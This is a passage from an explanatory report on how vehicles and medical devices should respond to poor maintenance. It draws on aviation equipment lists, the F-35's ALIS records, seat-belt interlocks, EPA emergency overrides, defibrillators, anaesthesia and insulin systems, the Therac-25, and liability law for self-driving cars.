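EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) gives an example of a five-column format that lists each item, its repair category, the number installed, the number that must work for departure and any conditions. AviationHunt's *The Definitive Guide to the Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* gives the deadlines for the four repair categories.

| Category | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry specifies, such as two flights |
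| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

According to Bentley (2017), the count for categories B, C and D starts on the day after someone discovers the fault.

Under the conditions in doc.surf's *Master minimum equipment list*, an Airbus A320 with one of its two landing lights broken may fly at night if its taxi and take-off lights work. If the second landing light also fails, the aircraft may fly only by day until a mechanic fixes one of them. When one light breaks, the captain writes the fault in the aircraft's log. A mechanic finds the light's entry on the list, tests the other lights, labels the broken one as inoperative and signs a deferral. If the airline's list puts the light in category C and the crew reported it on 1 June, the airline has until the end of 11 June to repair it.

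The US regulation that Code7700 reproduces requires the records available to the pilot to describe the broken equipment. Under international rules quoted in FAA (2019), the list helps the pilot in command determine whether a flight may begin. US rules also make that pilot responsible for judging whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight. The captain may therefore decline the A320 with one landing light even though the list permits the flight, perhaps because the destination is poorly lit and heavy rain is forecast.

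The captain can't accept an aircraft that the list rules out. Aero Corner's *The MEL* explains that no one has discretion over an item missing from the list. When the deadline for fixing a fault expires, the airline must repair the aircraft or ground it, and can't log the fault again as a new one. Regulators let many airlines extend some deadlines under an approved procedure. The manufacturer, airline and captain can each tighten the conditions, but none of them can loosen them alone.

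A carmaker could write a similar list for its cars, much as time-limited dispatch sets limits in flight hours for faulty engine controls. Unlike a captain, a car's owner has no training in judging the fault and no professional licence to lose, so safety has to depend more on the list's conditions.

### Fighters grounded by bad records

The F-35 fighter had a similar departure rule but much worse records. Its maintenance ran through the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which held electronic records of how much time certain parts had left before replacement. A jet could fly only if ALIS had a complete set of these records, so a missing record could ground it even if no one had measured an impairment.

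The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited five of the ten US F-35 sites. Its *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) reports that users at all five complained of wrong, corrupt or missing records, which often made ALIS mark a jet as unfit when mechanics knew its parts were sound. One site had between 0 and 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. GAO also cites the Pentagon's inspector general, who reported that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 came without their electronic records.

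One site lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 percent of its possible flying hours, waiting for answers to ALIS problems, mainly about part records. To avoid such delays, many squadron leaders overrode ALIS. Users at one site told GAO that their leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 faulty records. Practice varied between sites and types of part. One commander generally made mechanics correct the records first but would let jets fly with uncorrected records in a war.

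Crews also stopped trusting the system and kept their own spreadsheets of inspection deadlines and other critical data. One site estimated that this duplicate work took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, and an Air Force site had 20 people working full time on tracking ALIS problems. The spreadsheets added another risk, because someone could easily overlook an important entry. Users warned GAO that squadrons that kept ignoring false alerts might ignore a genuine one. These accounts are good evidence that false alarms led people to bypass a safeguard, but they don't show how many genuine alerts crews dismissed, if any.

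In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement called ODIN. It expected the first equipment that September and full operation in every squadron by December 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35's $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal year 2025. The programme office attributed the poor performance to too few spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and several other problems, so the decline is weak evidence about whether ODIN's records are more accurate. Finding that out would require a count of false groundings.

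### The seat-belt interlock

ALIS was often wrong about the aircraft. The seat-belt interlock on 1974 cars was usually right about the belt, and owners bypassed it anyway.

From August 1973, NHTSA required a seat belt interlock on new cars that lacked automatic protection such as air bags. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the people in the front seats sat down and then fastened their belts, which prevented the old trick of leaving a belt buckled behind the seat. The rule applied even to a driver who only wanted to idle the engine or move the car slowly.

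The board found only one earlier study of seat belt interlocks that NHTSA had funded, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock and on about 50 percent with just a buzzer and light, but the difference was not significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

The interlock worked well at first. A survey in 19 cities found that about 67 percent of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and light. Belt use then declined as more owners disconnected or bypassed the device. In *Auto Seat Belts*, the activist Phyllis Schlafly cited an insurance institute's finding that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 models had bypassed it, and admitted that she was one of them. Although she was campaigning against the interlock, the figure is consistent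 with the decline in belt use.

Congress received many angry letters about the seat-belt interlock requirement and ended it about 14 months after it began. *Public Law 93-492* (1974), passed that October, barred federal standards from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. It also let dealers disable the interlock at a buyer's request. The short chime and light that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers wore belts with the new reminder and 12.8 percent did without any reminder. Half a century later, *Nonuse of safety belts*, a section of the U.S. Code, still barred federal standards from requiring interlocks.

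A more recent trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used an interlock on the gear lever. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the interlock raised belt use more than an enhanced reminder did, but that 6 of the 16 part-time belt users got around it at least once, for example by sitting on the belt. The interlock also blocked all 16 drivers who said they always wore a belt, because they tried to put the car in gear before buckling up. Participants found interlocks no less acceptable than reminders, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019), but some worried that an interlock might stop them from driving in an emergency.

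The Transportation Research Board points out that a device that annoys people enough may have no effect, however well it works when connected. Owners who disconnected the 1974 interlock gave themselves an override that worked on every trip, left no record and never expired. A limited official override would be safer and would also address the trial participants' worry about emergencies.

An override is harder to justify for a scratched lidar than for an unfastened seat belt. The belt mainly protects its wearer, who can see whether it is fastened, while the scratched lidar endangers strangers to a degree its owner can't see. Even so, owners who feel trapped will be tempted to disable the monitor.

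### One emergency use for a diesel engine

In 2012, EPA's *Direct Final Rule for Heavy-Duty Highway Program* let manufacturers seek approval for settings that stop emission-control problems from cutting the power of ambulances and fire engines. This exemption is permanent for each vehicle. Fire chiefs had complained that fire engines were shutting down at fires to clean their exhaust systems, which left crews without water, according to American City & County's *EPA eases emergency response vehicle engine rules*.

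EPA's *Emergency Vehicle Rule* (2014) added a temporary override for ordinary off-road machines needed in an emergency, such as a generator powering a hospital or a bulldozer repairing a levee. Manufacturers may choose whether to offer it. The operator can use it once without asking anyone, perhaps by connecting a jumper wire, and it can lift the derate for up to 120 engine hours. The engine stores the number of uses in permanent memory. EPA also recommends a light or sound that continues until someone resets the override.

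The operator must switch the override off when the emergency ends, or once the fault is fixed or could reasonably be fixed. Within 60 days, the operator must send the manufacturer a report that explains the emergency and names an official who can verify it, such as a sheriff, fire marshal or hospital administrator. To use the override again, the operator needs the manufacturer's permission, plus a temporary code, a technician's visit or an equally secure method. Misuse can bring penalties for tampering, though EPA may reduce them for an operator who acted in good faith.

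EPA first proposed limiting the override to 24 hours and requiring operators to call the manufacturer before using it. Manufacturers replied that many engines had no panel for entering a code, so a technician would have to visit. They added that damaged roads and telephone networks had caused long delays after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. EPA accepted both points. Its final rule lets the operator act first and leaves officials to judge the emergency afterwards, because people could die while the operator waited for approval.

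EPA was stricter about what counts as an emergency. The derate must pose a significant risk to human life, though the risk may be indirect, as when a generator powers a data centre that routes emergency calls. Some commenters wanted to include threats to property, but EPA refused because most machines do something useful, so the exemption could have covered almost all ordinary work. It expected fewer than 100 reports a year nationwide.

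A 120-hour override would be far too long for the hospital car, because an override can restore a derated engine's full power but not a lidar's lost range. The car's override should last one trip and keep a speed limit in place.

### Keeping the override rare

Opponents of any override can point to the F-35 squadrons, where flying with bad records became normal. They can add that owners will always call the trip an emergency, whether they are frightened or late for work. NRDC and its partners similarly warn that without derates, diesel owners would be more likely to tamper with their emission controls.

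Frequent overrides can be safe. Airlines often fly with listed items broken, which is safe because engineers set the conditions in advance and each deferral expires. Squadron leaders, by contrast, made exceptions that varied from base to base, for alerts that were often false. Three limits would keep a car's override closer to the airlines' practice.

A time limit prevents an owner from using one emergency override for a month of ordinary driving. If the override ends on arrival, an owner who wants to commute in an unrepaired car must claim a new emergency for each trip.

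A log lets the maker see those claims. If 10,000 cars each start four times a day, with the single check that raises an alarm at 2.88 percent of starts, they would produce about 420,000 alarms a year. If one start in 10,000 is a medical emergency, about 42 of those emergencies would coincide with an alarm. A maker that finds 60 emergency overrides in its log has little cause for concern, but if it finds 6,000, owners are using the override to get to work. The log is useful only if someone reads it and compares it with what workshops find. If most of the overridden alarms turn out to be false, the maker should fix the detector before it blames the owners.

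Removing the override after repeated use deters false claims, but it could trap someone who has a second real emergency. EPA's design mostly avoids this because the operator loses only the power to act alone and can still ask for permission. A car could similarly allow one override without approval, then require a dispatcher's agreement for the next until a workshop has repaired the fault.

None of these limits would work for long if the car kept raising false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would reduce the 420,000 alarms to about 160,000, most of which would be real.

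### A rule for the hospital trip

The maker of the hospital car could start with a short list modelled on the airlines'.

| Fault | Emergency override | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar range down to 60 metres | Yes | City streets, at most 50 km/h |
| Camera calibration overdue | Yes | The cameras pass an alignment check |
| Software update six weeks late | Depends on the update | The maker has not marked it as critical to steering, braking or detecting obstacles |
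| All three together | Only if the maker has analysed the combination | The strictest of the conditions above, or a lower speed |
| Brakes fail their test | No | Ambulance or another vehicle |

The owner gets in and tells the car there is a medical emergency. While still parked, the car calls the ambulance service and tests its brakes and cameras. If a crew can arrive in eight minutes, the dispatcher tells the owner to wait and the car stays where it is. If the nearest crew is 40 minutes away and the car meets the conditions on the list, the dispatcher can approve one trip.

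The car then takes the city streets. From 50 kilometres an hour on worn tyres, it needs about 38 metres to stop, which is less than the 50 metres of lidar range it can count on after allowing for error in its estimate. If it averages 30 kilometres an hour and the detour is short, the 12-kilometre trip takes about 25 minutes. The dispatcher stays on the line and can send an ambulance to meet the car.

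If the call doesn't connect within a minute, the owner can start the trip alone, under the same limits. The owner can do this only once before a repair, like the first use of EPA's override. Ambulance services would have to agree to the dispatcher's role, and some might not want responsibility for a car they know nothing about. In that case, the maker's remote staff could give the approval, and the dispatcher would advise only on the patient and the ambulance.

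The override ends at the hospital. After that, the car accepts only a trip to a workshop or another approved emergency. The maker keeps the log and gives the owner 60 days to confirm the visit. An admission time is enough, and the owner doesn't have to disclose a diagnosis. If the owner stops answering during the drive, the car should continue to the hospital, because stopping at the kerb would delay treatment, unless the dispatcher has arranged for an ambulance to meet it.

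## What medical devices do when they are poorly maintained

Like the defibrillator in the earlier example, most life-sustaining devices should not withhold treatment because of a fault that is less dangerous than going without treatment. This rule applies the refusal threshold to patients who would be seriously harmed if the device refused. Some faulty devices should still refuse to operate, because the wrong treatment can be worse than none.

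### Basic safety, essential performance and alarms

IEC 60601-1, the main international standard for electrical medical equipment, distinguishes between basic safety and essential performance, either of which a fault can compromise. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable physical hazards, such as a defibrillator shocking the rescuer. Essential performance is any clinical function whose loss or decline would create an unacceptable risk, such as the defibrillator's ability to shock the patient. A defibrillator that switched itself off at every minor fault would protect the rescuer, but a patient who needed a shock could die without it.

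IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005) requires devices to be safe in normal use and after any single fault that could reasonably occur during their service life. Johner Institute's *Essential performance of medical devices*, a consultancy's guide, says this requirement also covers essential performance. A maker might meet it with a backup part, or with a warning early enough for someone to fetch another device. But planning for one fault at a time works as poorly for neglected medical devices as it does for neglected cars. A defibrillator forgotten for five years will have both an old battery and dried-out pads.

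A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-8, sets the priority of each alarm by how bad the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would begin.

| Harm if nobody responds | Too soon for anyone to act | Soon, but with time to act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

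A pump should sound its loudest alarm when its battery is about to run out while it is delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. If the pump is idle and overdue for service, it should give a low-priority message at most, because nurses would learn to ignore an alarm that sounded the same in both cases.

### What makers and owners must do

Since 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of public defibrillators to obtain premarket approval by showing that each model is safe and effective. Its quality rules for all device makers have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also keep their equipment safe.

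A gym or school that owns a defibrillator has much lighter federal duties. FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* lists the approved models and directs owners to a voluntary form for reporting problems. States can add their own duties, but *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* found that most states either omitted the elements needed to keep the devices working or did not require them of every programme. Some states may have tightened their laws since then.

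The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. If a patient's safety depends on a device's internal battery, the device must track the battery's state and warn when it becomes critical. The maker must also tell owners what maintenance to do and how often. Owners' duties come mostly from national law. Germany, for example, requires safety checks at least every two years on many higher-risk devices, but exempts a public defibrillator that tests itself if the owner inspects it regularly.

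### A defibrillator with an old battery

An automated external defibrillator (AED) may hang on a wall for years before someone who has never used one needs it immediately. It reads the heart's rhythm through two adhesive pads and advises a shock only if one could help.

The HeartStart FRx defibrillator tests its battery, pads and circuits every day, according to its maker, Philips (2019). A blinking green light means it passed. Single chirps mean a problem such as a low battery or damaged pads, and triple chirps mean a potentially serious fault that could prevent a shock. In an emergency, a rescuer should press the power button even if the device is chirping, because the battery may still hold enough charge. If the device won't start, the rescuer should fit a new battery, or take the old one out for five seconds and put it back. If that fails too, the rescuer should abandon the device and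 concentrate on CPR.

Reinserting the battery can clear some of the faults behind the triple chirp, but Philips allows this only during a rescue, when there is little to lose by trying. The reset may make the device indicate that it is ready when it still can't deliver a shock. Outside a rescue, the reset would silence the only warning that might have prompted a repair.

Treatment also takes priority over testing. Pressing the power button stops a self-test and makes the device available immediately. If the pads case is open when someone inserts a battery, the FRx skips the test, since a rescue may be under way.

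ZOLL, unlike Philips, tells owners not to use its AED Plus, or put it into service, if the status window shows a red X or the unit beeps. That is right for a device in a cabinet. But when a patient has collapsed and no other defibrillator is nearby, it is better to follow Philips's advice and try the device, as long as someone else continues chest compressions.

Defibrillator pads raise a similar problem because their gel dries out. Physio-Control's *LIFEPAK CR2 Defibrillator Operating Instructions* (2016) warns against using expired pads, which can burn the skin. The readiness light on that model goes out when the pads expire, but opening the lid still turns the device on. A burn is much less harmful than an untreated cardiac arrest, so someone with no other pads should use the expired ones.

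The expiry date on a defibrillator's pads is a schedule trigger, and the pads' electrical resistance can provide a condition trigger. In 2016 a maker recalled one batch of pads for the Powerheart G3 because some would expire before the date on the packet. Only a measurement could identify those pads, and Health Canada reported that rescuers could still use pads from the batch if their impedance, a measure of how strongly they resist current, had not exceeded the device's limit.

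A good warning reaches someone who can act on it. The LIFEPAK CR2 defibrillator sounds a tone every 15 minutes when it isn't ready, but nobody hears it in an empty sports hall, and owners can switch it off. With the right subscription, Physio-Control, its manufacturer, also emails the owner 60 and 30 days before the pads or battery expire, which leaves time to order replacements.

### What the failure reports can show

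In *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures*, DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues (2012) searched the FDA's database of problem reports from 1993 to 2008 for cases in which the patient had died. Two trained reviewers read each report, and a third reviewer or a committee settled their disagreements. The team found 1,150 failed attempts at defibrillation.

In 524 of the failures, the defibrillator advised a shock but didn't deliver it. In 252 it didn't finish analysing the rhythm, and in 37 it never switched on. Battery and power problems accounted for 23.2 percent of the failures and pads and connectors for 23.7 percent, or roughly 270 cases each, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Study*. The two reviewers initially agreed on the most likely cause in only 55.9 percent of cases, so the breakdown by cause is much less certain than these precise percentages make it look.

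The power failures are the most worrying for anyone who relies on self-diagnosis. In 54 cases the device announced a low battery, but in 110 it shut down unexpectedly. DeLuca and colleagues concluded that the self-tests had missed some of the conditions behind these shutdowns. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *AEDs save lives when they are properly maintained and used quickly* (2011) objects that a low-battery message shouldn't count as a failure, because it shows the warning working. That is a fair objection, but the message came weeks too late to help the patient.

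The study can't show how many of these failures came from neglect, because only 1.5 percent of the reports included maintenance records. But neglect can be fatal. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Portable defibrillators need regular maintenance to prevent failures* describes two deaths in Washington, D.C., one in a gym in 2011 and one in a Metro station in 2012, after defibrillators with dead batteries failed to work.

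The reports also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people used a defibrillator during those years. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation estimated that 4.4 million Americans had a cardiac arrest outside hospital in 15 years and concluded that failures occurred in a fraction of 1 percent of cases. But most of those patients never had a public defibrillator attached. The foundation estimates that laypeople use a public defibrillator in 2 to 4 percent of arrests, or 88,500 to 177,000 times over the period. Dividing the same 1,150 failures by that number of uses gives 0.6 to 1.3 percent, at least 25 times the figure based on all arrests. Neither figure is a real failure rate, since the reports include devices used by professional crews and leave out unreported failures.

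Inspections solve part of this problem because inspectors know how many devices they checked. *Trends in maintenance status and usability of public automated external defibrillators* covers 23,619 defibrillators inspected from 2013 to 2017. Of these, 3,646 (15.4 percent) were not ready to use. Among the unready devices, 84 percent had invalid pads, 22 percent had malfunctions and about 19 percent had bad batteries; some had more than one problem. The unready share did not improve steadily. It fell to 10.4 percent in 2014, rose to 22.0 percent in 2016 and was 14.8 percent in 2017.

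The 15.4 percent figure is not a failure rate, because an unready device might still have saved someone. It does show that neglect is common, and that the most common fault is one of the cheapest to fix. The inspectors also found that 44 percent of the devices were not usable around the clock. Three-quarters of those, or a third of all the devices, were out of reach for part of the day, however well their owners had maintained them.

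DeLuca and colleagues found that backup devices had delivered shocks in 13 percent of the failures they studied, and they recommended a second defibrillator at public sites where feasible. The foundation would prefer that owners maintain the first one. If 15.4 percent of devices are unready and their faults are independent, both devices in a pair will be unready only 2.4 percent of the time. But if the same manager looks after both, a lapse could let both sets of pads expire in the same week. Buying the pads six months apart would reduce that risk, though not as much as having a different owner for each device.

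### Skipping the anaesthesia check

An anaesthesia machine supplies oxygen and anaesthetic gas, and usually breathes for a patient who has stopped breathing. If it fails, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes, but a trained person is always present and can take over by squeezing a self-inflating bag.

*New Guidelines Available for Pre-Anesthesia Checkout* (Feldman, Olympio and colleagues, 2008) lists 15 checks for American staff to make at the start of each day, eight of which they repeat before every patient. They first check that the bag works and that they have a separate oxygen cylinder, so they confirm the substitute before they examine the machine. The full list typically takes less than five minutes, and the shorter one less than two.

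Modern anaesthesia machines do part of the check before use automatically, but each model checks different things, and staff can easily assume a machine has checked more than it has. An automatic leak test may miss a leak in the vaporiser, the part that adds the anaesthetic, if the vaporiser is off during the test. In *The Anesthesia Gas Machine*, Dosch and Tharp (2026) cite a review of legal claims over gas equipment in which the reviewers judged that a check before use could have prevented 35 percent of the cases. Claims are a skewed sample, since most near misses never lead to one, but they show that skipping the check can cause harm.

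Staff can still skip the check. A woman who needs an emergency caesarean may be worse off waiting five minutes for a check than having an anaesthetic from a machine that was working an hour ago. The 2008 guidelines allow the team to go ahead when the delay could harm the patient. Dosch and Tharp report that all new machines let staff bypass the electronic check in an emergency. On one model, the Aisys, staff can bypass it any number of times and have full use of the machine for as long as the emergency lasts, but a message stays on the screen until someone runs the check.

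A failed check is different from a skipped one. Dräger's *Instructions for Use Primus SW 2.n* classifies self-test faults as yellow or red. Staff can accept a yellow fault, such as a broken speaker, and start without that function. They must fix a red fault, such as a missing oxygen supply, before starting. If the oxygen sensor has failed, they need another way to monitor oxygen. It is reasonable to let an untested machine start but not one with a red fault, because the untested machine is probably sound and the other probably isn't. In both cases, staff have the bag for manual ventilation within reach.

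Maintenance can interrupt treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals used anaesthesia machines to ventilate patients for days. According to guidance from the University of Toronto (2020), Dräger's machines are due a system test every 24 hours. Without it, nobody has verified that the machine is ready, and its flow measurements may drift. The test takes up to eight minutes on one model, and staff must disconnect the patient and ventilate them by other means. The guidance therefore allows up to 72 hours between tests when clinical reasons rule out a daily one.

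GE Healthcare handles the same problem with an alarm. If its machine has been on for more than 12 hours without a power-up self-test, it displays a message asking staff to turn it off and on again. They should do this between patients, because an overdue test is a poor reason to interrupt an operation.

### Insulin without a glucose reading

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose, usually every five minutes, and a pump that adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within an hour or two. If the pump delivers none, acid can build up in the blood to dangerous levels within several hours, because pumps hold only fast-acting insulin and the body has no reserve.

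When glucose readings stop, an automated insulin pump should keep delivering insulin but stop adjusting the dose to estimated glucose levels. After 20 minutes without readings, Insulet's Omnipod 5 delivers either its recent automatic rate or the background rate the user programmed for that time of day, whichever is lower. Tandem's Control-IQ also waits 20 minutes, then returns to the programmed rate, capped at 3 units an hour.

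Unreliable readings can be more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, and a failing sensor reports 15 when the true level is a healthy 6. A full correction from 15 to 6 would take 3.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 9 when the person has only 6. Real insulin delivery systems limit how fast they respond, but they still need to detect a bad sensor and stop using its readings.

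Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first automated insulin system of its kind approved in the United States, required users to calibrate its sensor with a finger-prick blood test at least every 12 hours. If they didn't, the pump delivered insulin at a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes and then left automatic mode. It could still deliver insulin, but the user had to manage the doses. Many newer sensors are calibrated at the factory, so users don't have to remember to do it.

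The fallback works because an insulin rate that was sensible an hour ago is usually still tolerable. The hospital car cannot use the same fallback, because a steering angle that was right three seconds ago may now send it into a wall.

### Pumps and dialysis machines that stop

Infusion pumps, which push drugs or fluids into a vein, test their motor, sensors and alarms when turned on, and won't start an infusion if a critical test fails. If a pump finds a serious fault later, it stops and sounds an alarm. Stopping must not leave the line open, because gravity could then empty a bag of morphine into the patient. On a pump with several channels, a fault in one doesn't have to stop the others.

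Whether an infusion pump can safely stop depends on the drug it delivers. An antibiotic can usually wait half an hour for another pump. Noradrenaline, which raises dangerously low blood pressure, wears off in minutes, so an intensive care unit needs a spare pump close by. A worn battery that nobody has replaced may do no harm while the pump runs on mains power at the bedside, but may then cut off the drug when the patient is moved in a lift.

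A dialysis machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. It tests itself before each session and won't begin treatment if its main protective systems fail. Some models also won't begin treatment until they have run any overdue disinfection. It is reasonable to base this rule on a schedule, because the machine can't measure the bacteria in its own tubes.

During treatment, a dialysis machine's response depends on the fault. If it detects air in the blood line, it stops the blood pump and closes a clamp, since a large air bubble can kill the patient. If the dialysis solution is too hot or has the wrong salt content, the machine pauses treatment by diverting the solution away from the membrane, but keeps the blood moving so that it doesn't clot in the tubing while staff fix the problem.

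Neglect can defeat these protections. Dialysis clinics pass tap water through carbon filters to remove chloramine, a disinfectant that destroys red blood cells if it gets through the dialysis membrane. An exhausted filter lets chloramine through, and the machine's salt sensor won't detect it because the salt content hardly changes, so staff have to test the water themselves. If the water fails the test, they should stop treatment, because most patients can safely wait some hours.

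### A dose nobody could see

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows the danger of continuing after a fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The patient was due to receive 180 rads. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that suggested far too small a dose. The operator, who was used to minor faults, pressed a single key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

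A software error caused a massive radiation overdose, later estimated at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died five months afterward. Neglect did not cause the error, but it made the overdose harder to notice. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator couldn't see or hear that the patient was in pain. Engineers then tested the machine, could not reproduce the fault and let the clinic use it again. In April the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

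The software let the operator resume up to five times after an unexplained dose reading. It should have locked instead, because a course of radiotherapy can usually wait a day, while an overdose can kill. If waiting carries a loss of 1 unit, an overdose 1,000 and a normal treatment almost none, the machine should refuse to operate when the chance of an overdose exceeds about 0.1 percent. The chance is far higher than that when the machine cannot determine what dose it has just given.

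### Substitutes, time and the person present

Three facts explain most of the differences between these devices.

| Device | Substitute | Time to serious harm without treatment | Who is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public defibrillator | CPR, which rarely restarts the heart | Minutes | A bystander, often untrained |
| Anaesthesia machine | Hand-squeezed bag and separate oxygen | Minutes | A trained anaesthetist or nurse |
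| Automated insulin system | Preset rate, then injections | Hours | The wearer, who may be asleep |
| Infusion pump | A spare pump | Minutes to days, depending on the drug | A nurse, perhaps in another room |
| Dialysis machine | Another machine or a later session | Usually a day or more | A nurse or a trained patient |

How readily a device can refuse to operate depends on what can replace it, as well as on how long the patient can go without it. A patient may have only minutes without a defibrillator, and the same is true of an anaesthesia machine. The anaesthesia machine can still refuse to start over a red fault, because a skilled person is holding a good substitute. A patient can go hours without the insulin system but may sleep through its alarm, so it needs a fallback that works without anyone's help.

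The public defibrillator should try to work on an old battery because it has the weakest substitute and the least skilled user. But it won't deliver a shock if it detects a heart rhythm that a shock wouldn't help, because a shock could stop a heart that is beating normally. It withholds the shock even if the rescuer disagrees, as operators did in 149 of the cases that DeLuca and colleagues reviewed.

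## Who answers for maintenance, and when a refusal is a repair lock

If the hospital car hits a pedestrian, a court may have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the owner who never replaced the scratched lidar cover. The rules on who pays for the injuries also influence how makers design cars. A maker has more reason to make a neglected car slow down or refuse to drive if it must pay for such crashes than if it can blame the owner. Even a maker that can blame the owner may still want its cars to refuse if the repairs bring money to its own workshops.

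### Four parties to one crash

| Party | Usual duty | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design a safe car, give workable maintenance instructions, supply updates, act on known defects | May answer for a cover that ice scrapers ruin, or for checks that miss the damage |
| Owner | Follow the instructions and keep the car roadworthy | Skipped the cover, the calibration and the update |
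| Fleet operator | The owner's duties, usually with trained staff and records | Would probably have found the scratches at a morning check |
| Insurer | Pay the victim, then recover money from whoever was at fault | Pays the pedestrian and may then claim from the owner or the maker |

An owner's neglect rarely frees the maker of all liability. In California, juries have been able to divide the blame in product liability cases since the state's supreme court decided *Daly v. General Motors* in 1978. If a defective car causes its owner $1 million of injuries and the jury puts 40 percent of the blame on the owner's neglect, the maker pays $600,000. Makers must also allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as people scraping ice off a sensor cover.

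The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). This makes sense for steering and braking, which a passenger can't influence. But it leaves open who is responsible for the condition of the sensors, because the owner neglected them in the months and years before the trip.

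### The clause California deleted

General Motors once suggested a much simpler rule, under which makers would escape liability for a crash if the owner had not maintained the car to the maker's specifications. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included the rule in a draft of the regulations it was writing in 2017 for the public use of self-driving cars. It deleted the provision late that year after reviewing public comments, according to the Associated Press' *California regulators nix rules limiting carmaker liability* (2017). John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, called the deletion a major victory and said the clause could have excused a maker because an owner hadn't cleaned the sensors properly. In its reply, GM didn't defend the clause but said it appreciated the department's transparency.

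Simpson was an opponent, but the worry was reasonable. The Associated Press mentions no requirement that the missed maintenance caused the crash. Under a rule without that requirement, a maker could cite an overdue tyre rotation in its defence after its software drove through a red light. The maker also writes the maintenance specifications, so it could strengthen its defence by adding tasks. Suppose a manual lists 40 tasks and a careful owner has a 98 percent chance of completing each one on time. The chance of completing all 40 on time is only 45 percent, so more than half of careful owners would have a lapse that the maker could use against them.

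The clause would also have given makers less reason to detect neglect. If a scratched sensor cover protects the maker in court, the maker gains little by building a car that detects the scratches and stays off fast roads.

California's rules took effect in April 2018 without the exemption. State law requires a maker to show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages for crashes its autonomous vehicles cause. The owner also needs insurance or other proof of funds. *Potential Draft Regulatory Language*, an informal text the California DMV later issued for public feedback on new rules, keeps these duties separate. The maker's proof of funds does not absolve the owner, and the financial section has no exception for poor maintenance.

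The same draft describes a recorder that stores technical information about the sensors from the 30 seconds before a collision. That information could show whether the lidar's short range contributed to the crash, which matters more than whether the owner missed a maintenance appointment. The state's autonomous vehicle statute requires a car to alert its operator when it detects a failure of the automated technology, and to be able to stop if the operator can't take over. It doesn't require a car to refuse a trip because maintenance is overdue.

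### Britain pays the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that the owner was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

Section 4 of the Act covers one kind of neglect, the failure to install a safety-critical software update. An insurer may exclude or limit its liability for an insured person's own losses if the accident was a direct result of that failure and the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if it would be unsafe to use the vehicle without it.

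The exclusion doesn't apply to a pedestrian's claim, so the Act protects people who had no say in the car's upkeep. The insurer still pays, but it may recover the money from the insured person who failed to install the update, as far as the policy allows. A victim with serious injuries might receive £3 million, and few owners could repay that, so insurers would bear most of the cost of such claims and pass it on through premiums.

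The Act treats neglected hardware differently. It bars insurers from limiting this liability except as section 4 permits, and section 4 covers only software. If the scratched cover caused the crash, the insurer could not use a policy term excluding badly maintained sensors to avoid paying, even for the owner's own injuries. A court could still reduce the owner's compensation for contributory negligence.

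In the hospital case, much would depend on what warning the car had displayed about the late update. If the screen had read "do not use automated driving until you install this", the owner could hardly claim not to have known. If the update was one of several under a menu heading such as "improvements", the insurer would have a much weaker case. A car that refused to drive itself without the critical update would prevent most of these disputes, but the 2018 Act leaves that choice to the maker.

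The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurance scheme and adds duties for companies. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for driving itself safely and lawfully. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee its trips and be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The owner of the hospital car therefore couldn't run it alone.

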